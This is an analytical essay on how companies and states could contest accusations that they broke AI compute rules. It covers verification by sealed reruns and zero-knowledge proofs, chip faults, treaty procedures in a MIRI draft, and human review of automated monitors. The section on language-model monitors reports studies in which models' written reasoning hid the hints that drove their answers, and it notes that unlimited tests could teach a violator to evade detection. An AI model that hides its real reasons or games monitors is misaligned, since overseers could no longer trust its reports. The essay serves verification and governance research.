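Anti-doping laboratories can repeat a test because they keep part of the evidence untouched. Officials divide an athlete's urine between an A bottle and a B bottle and seal both. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can have the B sample opened and tested in front of a representative, and if the second result does not confirm the first, the case normally ends. In 2003 the Kenyan runner Bernard Lagat missed the world championships because his A sample tested positive for EPO, a banned hormone that increases red blood cells, and his B sample cleared him only after the championships had ended.

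A data centre could keep a sealed second copy of its power readings and logs. That would reveal whether someone had altered the first copy or made a mistake in analysing it. But if the meter was faulty, both copies would contain the same error, so a second meter would protect the accused better.

The Athlete Biological Passport is closer to an AI monitor because it relies on indirect signs of doping. It tracks an athlete's blood values over several years, and an algorithm predicts that person's normal range from earlier values. At the usual setting, about one clean profile in 100 would trigger a flag. An expert then reviews the profile without knowing the athlete's name. If that expert suspects doping, two more join, and the case proceeds only if all three agree. The athlete receives the file and can offer an explanation, such as illness or training at altitude, which the experts must consider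 before anyone brings a charge.

This process can still harm innocent people while it runs. The Czech cyclist Roman Kreuziger missed the 2014 Tour de France because of his biological passport. A Czech tribunal cleared him, and the authorities dropped their appeal in 2015 after obtaining new information. The three experts who give the first opinion also judge the athlete's reply to it, so they may be reluctant to change their minds. For AI, a different panel could consider the reply. The first reviewers could still work without knowing who is accused, which matters when the accused may come from a rival country.

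### Checking records in a sealed room

Computers could do some of this checking without any person reading the secrets. The design by Cankaya has five main steps:

1. Network taps turn the data centre's traffic into hashes (short codes), which both sides store. Only the company keeps the traffic.
2. The company lists which job each group of hashes belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company must produce the original data.
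4. Computers in a sealed room on the company's premises check the data against the hashes and rerun the work.
5. Three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the company, the verifier and a third party, compare their results. If they agree, the system releases a short answer in a format both sides chose beforehand.

The hashes are cryptographic commitments that stop the company from changing its records after an accusation. A committed record can still be false, so the taps must collect the data independently. The machine that reruns the work never receives the company's claimed result, so it can't fake a match.

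If the company cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the company may have lied about the job, or equipment may have failed. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the room and the disagreement is investigated.

The system would need some changes to serve the accused too. Cankaya lets the verifier choose which records to check, but an accused company should be able to choose some as well. Random checks cannot clear it of a specific charge. If 300 random records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all records are false, but one illegal job could be in that 1%. The company would do better to have the whole disputed job rerun. A three-hour job on 2,000 chips uses 6,000 chip-hours, so rerunning it would cost about $15,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. A sealed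 cluster of 100 similar chips could finish in 60 hours.

The records must also still exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might keep data for only a few days to protect customers' privacy, especially if the verifier has found no discrepancies. A company accused a month later might have deleted its best evidence. Cost is not a good reason to delete the records early, because Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a large model.

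Very short answers protect secrets but are difficult to contest. An answer such as "Record 4,711 failed" lets the company find the job in its own files but not learn why it failed. The two sides could agree to release more detail after a failure, such as the first step at which the results differed. The verifier could also commit to a hash of its test software before the check, which would keep the test secret but prevent anyone from changing it to fit the accusation.

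Harack describes a small demonstration of this, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. It relied on confidential computing, security features in commercial chips that keep data hidden during processing. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it if a state such as the United States or China tries hard to break in. Cankaya's sealed room, which is still a design, is meant for that harder case.

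### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. It is a mathematical certificate showing that a computer performed a stated calculation correctly on committed data, without revealing the data. The company would produce the certificate itself, so its secrets would never enter a machine that the verifier controlled.

These proofs are becoming much cheaper for inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved answers from a 32-billion-parameter model in 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute them. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) cost 6.4 cents. If the same ratio applied to the cloud company's three-hour test, proving all of it would cost between $600,000 and $750,000, so the company would probably prove only a sample. *Sable*'s proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.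 The paper describes another system, Anthropic's FlashProve, that hides the weights and works on a 400-billion-parameter model, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token of an answer.

A faster method checks random paths through a model's calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that it takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier zero-knowledge system on a model with 7 billion parameters. But the company has to reveal the weights along each path that is checked.

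Training is harder to prove. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It is faster for a company to prove how well its finished model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that this takes 16 to 131 seconds per test for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof would not help a company accused of using too much computing, because test results do not show how much computing was used to train the model.

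*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to verify a whole training run. The developer would commit to intermediate results during training and prove only the steps an auditor picks. The paper estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable prototype would take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), both of which are common in leading models.

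An accused company also can't always produce a proof after the work is done. Solberg's system works with whole numbers, while AI chips usually round fractions, so the company must run a special version of its model from the start. That version chose the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. Cankaya considers it an open problem to prove the original rounding. For ordinary work already done, a sealed rerun is the more realistic defence.

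### A mismatch caused by a faulty chip

Suppose the verifier checks a job that the cloud company ran in March. The data matches its hash, but the rerun produces different numbers. The verifier suspects that the company misdescribed the job to hide something.

The company first checks whether the rerun used the right settings. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that Nvidia chips can repeat a language model's work exactly if the rerun uses the same type of chip, software, weights, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Separate chips of the same type gave identical results. Certain programs for compressed models were exceptions because they added numbers in an unpredictable order. An honest job could fail the check if the company had recorded a batch of nine requests as eight.

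Requiring every bit to match is also safer than allowing a margin of error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that, in a common low-precision number format, results differed so much between devices that a margin wide enough to allow for the differences could also hide cheating.

In this example, the company's settings are correct, and a second rerun on another machine matches the first. The rerun equipment is therefore probably sound, which leaves the company's original chip or the company's honesty in doubt.

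Chips do sometimes make errors without warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with 15 healthy ones. The healthy machines always gave identical results. The faulty ones often made errors in bursts, and three made none in one experiment, so a single clean test would not prove that the company's chip was healthy. The company repeats the job 1,000 times on that chip under supervision and gets 12 wrong results. Five other chips of the same type get none.

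The verifier then reruns 300 older jobs from the suspect chip and 300 from neighbouring chips. Only the suspect chip's jobs fail, and the failures begin in February and affect unrelated customers. If the company had been hiding a forbidden project, the failures would more likely be concentrated in one customer's jobs or one kind of work.

The errors may also form a recognisable pattern. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre chip. About half of the wrong values were zeros, and errors often recurred at regular intervals in memory. The patterns varied depending on which part of the chip was faulty, and the researchers suggest they could help locate a fault.

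The explanation is plausible given how often these errors occur. Ma and colleagues note that Meta blamed silent errors for six interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. That is one interruption for every 3.5 million chip-hours. At that rate, the cloud company's 2,000 chips would have about five a year. The real number of errors could be higher, because not every error interrupts a job.

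This evidence should be enough for the verifier to withdraw the finding, provided the company did not install a broken chip after the accusation. To rule that out, the verifier would need to have recorded the chip's serial number and sealed the machine when it found the mismatch. The fault must also explain the whole discrepancy, and a broken chip can explain wrong numbers but not thousands of missing chip-hours.

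### When the monitor is a language model

If a language model made the finding, the accused would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and everything it processed before producing the finding. Cankaya's results suggest that the verifier could then reproduce the original answer exactly, including any random choices if it had saved the number that generated them. A match would show that the model had produced the finding from those inputs, but not that the finding was correct.

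More useful tests would vary the conditions. Reviewers could run the model 100 times with different random choices. If only 55 runs produced the accusation, the original finding would be little better than a coin toss. Reviewers could also change details that should not matter, such as the company's nationality, and see whether the result changed.

The most valuable test would use cases known to be innocent, especially ones like the disputed case. If the model flagged none of 300 known bulk tests as violations, its false-positive rate for bulk tests would probably be below 1%. The accused should be able to supply some of the cases, but only a limited number, because a violator could use unlimited tests to learn how to avoid detection.

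A language model can also write out its reasons, but these may not be what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A monitor could likewise accuse a company because of a rumour in the company's file, then give a plausible technical reason instead.

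In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

METR (2025) also found evidence that written reasoning can be informative. It repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the models almost always revealed that they had used the hints. A monitor's reasoning may therefore be more revealing for a long calculation than for a quick judgement. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

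A tribunal could treat the model's reasons as claims to check. If those reasons include a one-second rhythm at 2 a.m., an expert can look for it in the power trace and consider what else might have caused it. Cankaya describes a prototype by Hausenloy and Li that gives a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind it. Another system returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which protects secrets better but gives the accused almost nothing to rebut. The tribunal should uphold a finding only if the evidence supports it without the model's explanation.

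### Questions that inspection cannot answer

None of these methods can establish intent. Logs might prove that an engineer started a training run above the legal limit, but not whether the engineer did so deliberately or typed an extra zero by mistake. Messages and interviews may help, though people can lie in both.

Inspecting declared chips also cannot prove that a company has no others. Perfect records from one data centre would not rebut a claim that the company was training a forbidden model in another building. The accuser would need evidence that the other building existed, because the company cannot produce records for a place it says it does not have.

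A computer also cannot determine what a vague rule means. A sealed rerun could show that a researcher's method cut the computing needed to train one model by 30%. Under the MIRI draft, someone with authority to interpret the agreement would still have to decide whether that cut was dramatic enough to be restricted.

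## How could a state contest a finding against it?

A state accused of breaking an arms control agreement usually has to persuade other governments that the evidence is wrong, because few treaties give it a hearing before independent judges. Two nuclear suspicions were largely answered this way, one in eleven weeks and the other in about two years. The MIRI draft would give an accused state five days to explain itself, and in an emergency another state could attack before the explanation arrived.

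### The Kara Sea tremor

On 16 August 1997 a small tremor (magnitude 3.5) occurred in the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) explains that although the treaty was not in force, a secret test would have violated international law, which forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's "object and purpose".

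Computers at a data centre in Virginia, a prototype for the treaty's permanent centre in Vienna, located the tremor within about an hour. They used signals from Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and ruled out the test site as its source. The centre's analysts confirmed this a few days later.

People made the mistake. Smith (1997) reports in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that the CIA was already suspicious because satellites had photographed test equipment going into the ground on Novaya Zemlya. A committee of about ten government specialists discarded the signals from the Russian and Swedish sensors, which it judged badly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have come from the test site. The committee's alert of 18 August left out this doubt and accidentally gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test. American diplomats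 then complained to Moscow, and the suspicion became public before the end of the month.

Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, RFE/RL reported. Some of the best evidence in its favour came from a research station in northern Finland that was not part of the treaty's network. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, compared the station's recordings of the tremor and of a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. Earthquakes and explosions both send out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for the test. At typical speeds of 8 and 4.6 kilometres a second, each extra kilometre adds about 0.09 seconds, so the tremor was nearly 90 kilometres farther from the station than the test. A separate analysis, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*,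 placed the tremor at least 80 kilometres east of the test site.

Two other signs pointed to an earthquake. The pressure waves were weak compared with the shear waves, whereas explosions produce relatively strong pressure waves. An aftershock also followed about four hours later, and Richards and Kim say that a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would not have produced a detectable one.

The CIA's committee withdrew the link to the test site in a classified report in early September. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), which was not released to the public until 4 November, called the tremor "almost certainly" not nuclear. The agency would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. It also maintained that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on Novaya Zemlya that August. Russia said these had involved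 no nuclear fission, and the seismic data from the Kara Sea could not show whether that was true.

The automatic result was therefore more accurate than the official accusation. An accused state could use such a record in its defence, but only if the record is available. In September 1997 Pentagon officials stopped the data centre's director from presenting the centre's analysis at a scientific meeting.

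### The uranium particles in Iran

In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, where Iran was building centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran had not declared any such material. The inspectors gave Iran the results on 11 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran replied that imported centrifuge parts had carried the particles into the country. The United States alleged that Iran had produced the material itself, according to Arab News' *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium*.

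Samples from Iran alone could not easily settle this, because either explanation could account for particles on the machines. The inspectors needed to examine similar parts that had never been in Iran. Iran gave them a list of its imported parts in October 2003, but they did not receive parts for comparison from another country until May 2005. Arab News identifies Pakistan as the supplier of Iran's parts. The laboratory finished its work that August. In September 2005, more than two years after Iran had first seen the accusation, the IAEA reported that the results "tend, on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. In early 2006, the IAEA was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones (IAEA, 2006).

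Iran had damaged its own credibility. In July 2003 it refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop called Kalaye Electric, then altered the building before admitting them in August. It also said it had never tested centrifuges with uranium, but according to the IAEA's report of November 2003, it admitted in October that it had done so in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas that Iran had previously said might have leaked through faulty valves. The agency also had evidence from one room at Kalaye, where in early 2004 it thought the contamination suggested more than trace quantities of uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*.

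Despite the earlier falsehoods, the agency tested Iran's explanation for the particles. The explanation was largely correct, though Iran had broken its reporting duties in other ways.

In September 2003 the IAEA's board called on Iran to suspend enrichment, and Iran announced a suspension in November, 21 months before the laboratory finished. An earlier result might not have prevented the suspension, given Iran's other failures. But a state with no other failures could face the same delay if the evidence that would clear it were in another country. A government accused of hiding AI chips, for example, might need sales records from a foreign supplier that had no duty to provide them.

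### What existing treaties give an accused state

The test-ban organisation separates detection from accusation. Its data centre sends governments automatic lists of events within hours, followed by a bulletin that analysts have checked. Richards and Kim describe the same arrangement at the prototype, which supplied data and left each government to decide whether an event was an explosion. An accused state gets the same data as its accuser and can start its own analysis immediately. However, no neutral body declares it innocent, so a mistaken accuser can be slow to admit the error.

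The treaty also lets a state ask another for clarification, which is due within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council must approve an inspection. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests. No state can use these powers yet, because the treaty has not entered into force.

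The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes inspections easier to start. A state that is asked for clarification has ten days to reply. Another state can also demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused can cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

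No state appears to have ever requested such an inspection. Accusers have also bypassed the slower procedure. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England in March 2018, Britain gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain. Russia replied that the convention entitled it to ten days. Britain later charged three men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers. An accused state may therefore invoke a fair procedure even when the accusation is well founded.

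The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, came closest to giving states a trial. Expert reviewers checked each country's emissions records and referred problems to an enforcement branch of ten people who did not represent their governments. The accused state could reply in writing and ask for a hearing. It then received a preliminary finding, which it could answer before the final decision.

Croatia used this procedure in 2009. It had added 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its baseline, which would have let it emit more. Croatia relied on an earlier decision by the parties to the parent climate convention, made partly because power plants elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia had once supplied Croatia with electricity. The enforcement branch heard Croatia's case but ruled that the decision did not apply under Kyoto, and suspended Croatia from emissions trading.

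Croatia had a real chance to argue its case at the hearing, but its appeal, filed in January 2010, depended on a political vote. An appeal could succeed only if a state had been denied due process in a case about its emissions target and three-quarters of the voting parties agreed. Even then, the case would return to the enforcement branch. The parties discussed Croatia's appeal without reaching a decision, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. It regained its trading rights in 2012 after accepting the lower baseline.

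### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Suppose the cloud company from the earlier example is in Brazil, and the United States suspects that its bulk test was an illegal training run. Under Article XI of the draft, the United States would notify Brazil, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the United States found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could take the matter to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

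If both members agreed, the Council could then approve a challenge inspection under Article X. Brazil would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Brazil would have some protection. It must approve the inspectors, the inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement, and the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

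If the Council decided that Brazil had broken the agreement, it could impose more monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include military force. Article XI allows closed technical sessions but does not guarantee Brazil a hearing, access to all the evidence, written reasons or an appeal. It sets no standard of proof. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, but Brazil has no right to the same information.

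Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They note that the convention encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their Article XI does not mention the court.

| Agreement | When an inspection or case goes ahead | Time to answer | Special route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | 30 of 51 council members vote for an inspection | 48 hours | None |
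| Chemical Weapons Convention | A state demands an inspection and three-quarters of the council do not block it | 10 days for a clarification | None |
| Kyoto Protocol | Expert reviewers report a problem | 10 weeks, or 4 in a faster procedure | To all parties, on due process in emissions-target cases |
| MIRI draft (proposed) | The United States and China both agree to an inspection | 5 days | None |

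### Who would judge a Council member?

Under the MIRI draft, an accused Council member could block the case against it. The Council acts only by consensus, and the draft does not exclude a member from decisions about itself. If China accused the United States of illegal training, a challenge inspection and a formal finding would both require American consent. Without it, China would have to rely on routine monitoring and its own intelligence. Council members' advantage over other states might be permanent, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the Council would consist of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately".

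Consensus gives other states some protection too. The United States could not obtain a ruling against Brazil without persuading China. But Brazil would have no vote, and the two powers might trade concessions over its case for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Scher and colleagues defend a small Council, arguing that the agreement could not work without both the United States and China and that fewer members can act faster. Another version of the draft, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by MIRI researchers, shares power more widely. Under its *Article III*, a conference of all member states elects the Council and considers questions of compliance. Its *Article X* lets a majority of the Council approve an inspection, so the Council could inspect the United States over its objection if enough other members agreed. That would be fairer to smaller countries, but it might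 discourage the United States and China from joining.

### Could an attack come before the answer?

The MIRI draft allows force before an accused state has answered. Article XII authorises protective actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. They may include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But this order does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the attacking state would decide for itself whether it faced one. It would not have to wait for Article XI's five days or for a Council ruling.

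The draft presumes that unauthorised training aims at superintelligence, which increases the danger to an innocent state. An accuser would need credible evidence of the excessive training but might not need separate evidence of its purpose. A mistaken estimate of computing power could then become grounds for an attack.

The attacking state must publicly state the purpose of its action, the targets and when the action will end. It may delay this statement for security reasons and does not have to include its evidence. Other members must not retaliate against an action that meets the draft's conditions. The Council would later review whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a finding against itself. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* would at least require the Council to report its review to the conference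 of all members.

Scher and colleagues halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day deadline because digital developments can spread fast, and they suggest that even five days may be too long. They also hope that a quick ruling will persuade states to wait for it before they attack. A slower procedure might therefore be worse for the accused if it led an impatient rival to act alone.

Their concern about time is reasonable. At the chip speed they assume, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would cross the draft's upper training threshold in about 14 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint. Daley (2026) also warns in *Proving the Negative* that a system that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley recommends monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such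 as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

But gathering evidence can take longer than a short deadline allows. The CIA took more than two weeks to withdraw its mistaken location for the Kara Sea tremor, although the correct one had been available within an hour. Tracing the Iranian particles took two years because the inspectors needed parts from abroad. An innocent state could meet a five-day deadline if it had sealed records ready, but it would have to ask for more time if it needed help from a foreign laboratory or supplier. Pausing the disputed computing job would protect the accuser during that wait and do far less harm than a strike.

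Scher and colleagues also argue that states will use force against a serious threat whatever an agreement says, so an explicit article can at least limit that force. The limits on occupation, civilian harm and the length of an action support that argument. They would help more if, before attacking, a state had to show its evidence to somebody who could object.

### Letting an anomaly trigger the challenge

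Another proposal would remove the need for a state to accuse anyone. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make it in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which came out of a research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. They imagine an international body that monitors power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge.

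Their reason is that states historically have not asked for challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. A small country might hesitate to accuse a state that China or the United States protects. An automatic trigger would apply the same rule to powerful and small states, and an inspection might cause less offence if no rival had asked for it.

Treaties already tend to give such work to neutral inspectors. The centre's database covers 99 verification arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that international bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenges, but only 21% of arrangements overall. These figures count what treaties provide for, so they do not show that neutral inspectors did the job better. They also offer no precedent for letting software make the accusation.

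False alarms would be a serious problem even at the rate Kimpson and colleagues reached in simulation, which was three in 2,000 days of honest operation. At that rate, a country with 100 honest data centres would face about 55 false challenges a year, well above the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections. If the limit applied to automatic challenges, false alarms could use it up and leave no inspections for a real violation. If it did not, such a country would have inspectors at its data centres about once a week.

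It is unclear who would answer for an automated monitor's false findings. A government that makes a false accusation loses credibility, and the test-ban treaty would let its Council penalise a government for an abusive one. Software has no reputation to lose and cannot pay the costs, so responsibility would have to fall on the body that ran the monitor or on the states that chose its threshold.

That choice would be political as well as technical. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. States negotiating an automatic trigger would have the same argument about its threshold.

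A safer version would let an anomaly trigger only a request for clarification. The accused state could send its job records, and inspectors would visit only if the records did not explain the pattern. No state would need to accuse a powerful neighbour, as before, and most false alarms might be resolved by exchanging documents.

### What a state owes when it accuses another

Unless a treaty says otherwise, a government can publicly accuse another state without showing its evidence. In a 2018 speech about cyberattacks, Britain's attorney general said that international law did not require a state to disclose the information behind such an accusation. A UN expert group that included the United States, China and Russia had agreed in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts brought against states "should be substantiated", but this was a non-binding recommendation about cyber operations.

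A state that requests an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must include in its request the information that caused its concern and must not make unfounded requests. The MIRI draft requires "credible information" before a challenge inspection but does not require the accusing state to share that information with the accused state.

An accuser must also show that the state is legally responsible for the company's actions. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, which courts widely follow, a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The American claim that Chinese companies distilled models "likely" with their government's knowledge would not meet that test, because a government can know about an action without directing it.

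The MIRI draft would make a state easier to blame, because each member promises not to permit illegal training by anyone in its territory. Brazil, for example, could break the agreement by tolerating a company's illegal run, even if the government had not ordered it. Its best defence would be to show that it had not known about the run. Once Brazil found out, the draft would require it to halt and report the run.

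The rules become stricter when the accuser acts on the accusation. A state may stop trading with another or ban its officials from visiting if no treaty forbids this. It may also respond to a violation with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its own duties under a treaty. Countermeasures cannot include military force. Under the Commission's rules, the state must first ask the accused to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent measures sooner. Some governments dispute the duty to give notice in cyber cases. If the accusation proves wrong, the state that took the countermeasures may have broken the law.

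Force needs a separate justification. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. The MIRI draft goes further and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against the development of superintelligence. Training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. States that joined the agreement would have accepted Article XII in advance, but lawyers could still dispute whether a treaty can authorise pre-emptive strikes. The agreement would not bind a state that had not joined.

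An accused state may win this argument too late for it to matter. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, near Kuwait. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days later. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile, and that the attack on the platforms was not lawful self-defence. Iran still received no compensation, because the court could hear the case only under a treaty that protected trade between the two countries, and it found that the attacks had not interrupted any of that trade.

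## Can an accusation made by a machine be legitimate?

A machine's accusation can probably justify asking a company for an explanation, but it cannot justify a penalty unless an independent person or body can examine the evidence and overturn the finding. A ruling is legitimate if the accused has good reason to accept it as binding, even when it goes against them. Accuracy alone does not provide that reason. If a rival secretly controlled the monitor, for example, its finding might be correct, but the accused would still have no reason to accept it as binding.

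Some legal scholars think only an accountable person or body may make an accusation. Some researchers hope a well-tested AI could eventually judge disputes more neutrally than people do. A harsher view is that no procedure can legitimise a monitor whose owner also writes the rules and appoints the judges.

### Why an answerable person should make the accusation

If an official accused a cloud company of illegally training an AI model, the company's lawyers could question the official, who might lose their job if the accusation was reckless. Software can also flag a suspected violation, but nobody can hold the software responsible if it is wrong.

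Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, warns that officials who hear appeals tend to presume that computers are infallible, so a hearing may give the accused no real chance. Citron's remedies include keeping an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, teaching hearing officers about this bias, and having them explain in writing how much they relied on the computer. Citron accepts automation where consistency matters more than discretion, but not for rules that let people plead extenuating circumstances.

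Citron also argues that courts applying the *Mathews* test would undervalue expert examination of software. Suppose an expert charges $200,000 to find a fault that cost one claimant $3,000. The examination looks too expensive for that case alone, but if the fault affected 1,000 people, correcting it would save them $3 million.

Those accused would still need a way to challenge individual findings even if the monitor had been thoroughly audited. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, note that American proposals focus on reducing system-wide risk, and argue for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions. An audit might show that a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest workloads, but only the cloud company's engineers would know that the workload flagged on a particular night was a bulk test. One model they study is the American law on disputed credit card charges,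 which lets a customer withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates.

Challenges to algorithmic decisions rarely succeed without evidence about the system. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal disputes over such decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. Stewart cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, so some could have been classed as having access because their case was strong.

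### Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

An accountable official offers little protection if they can't tell when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. An agency may be able to avoid the restrictions in the first group by having somebody sign each result. Green concludes that most research contradicts the assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms.

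People who review a machine's findings can trust them too much or override them wrongly. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode a risk tool's advice, frequently to detain people it had recommended releasing. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk model's errors.

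A large experiment has since supported Green's conclusion. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes how about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They did not simply approve the advice, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the other, about 55% of the time.

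People can also lose trust in software that deserves it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. An inspector who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms might similarly dismiss a real violation.

Explaining the finding to the reviewer may not help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce that overreliance when its answer is easy to check. A reviewer could easily check a finding that points to a particular job record, whereas citing "a pattern consistent with training" would mainly encourage the reviewer to agree.

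*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several other remedies. Reviewers can reach their own view before they see the machine's, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Their managers can audit a sample of the cases where they agreed. Reviewers also need enough time for each case, which would be difficult to provide with today's error rates. If the cloud company's chips produced 5,000 false alarms a day and each took five minutes to review, that one site would need about 52 people working eight-hour shifts.

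Green also objects that human oversight can shift blame onto the overseer. If an official approves a finding that they could not realistically have known was false, the monitor's maker and the government that bought it can both blame the official. The EU institutions' privacy regulator, the EDPS (2025), says that adding a person should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The people who chose and tested the monitor should therefore answer for its errors too.

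### What makes a decision seem fair?

People judge a decision partly by how it was made. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 267 people were told about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused them a loan. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a person oversaw the software and whether Kim could contest the result. They also varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure and of the information Kim received on scales from −3 to 3.

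| Feature | Effect on perceived fairness | Share of the variation it explained, after excluding the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The information seemed fairer | 22% |
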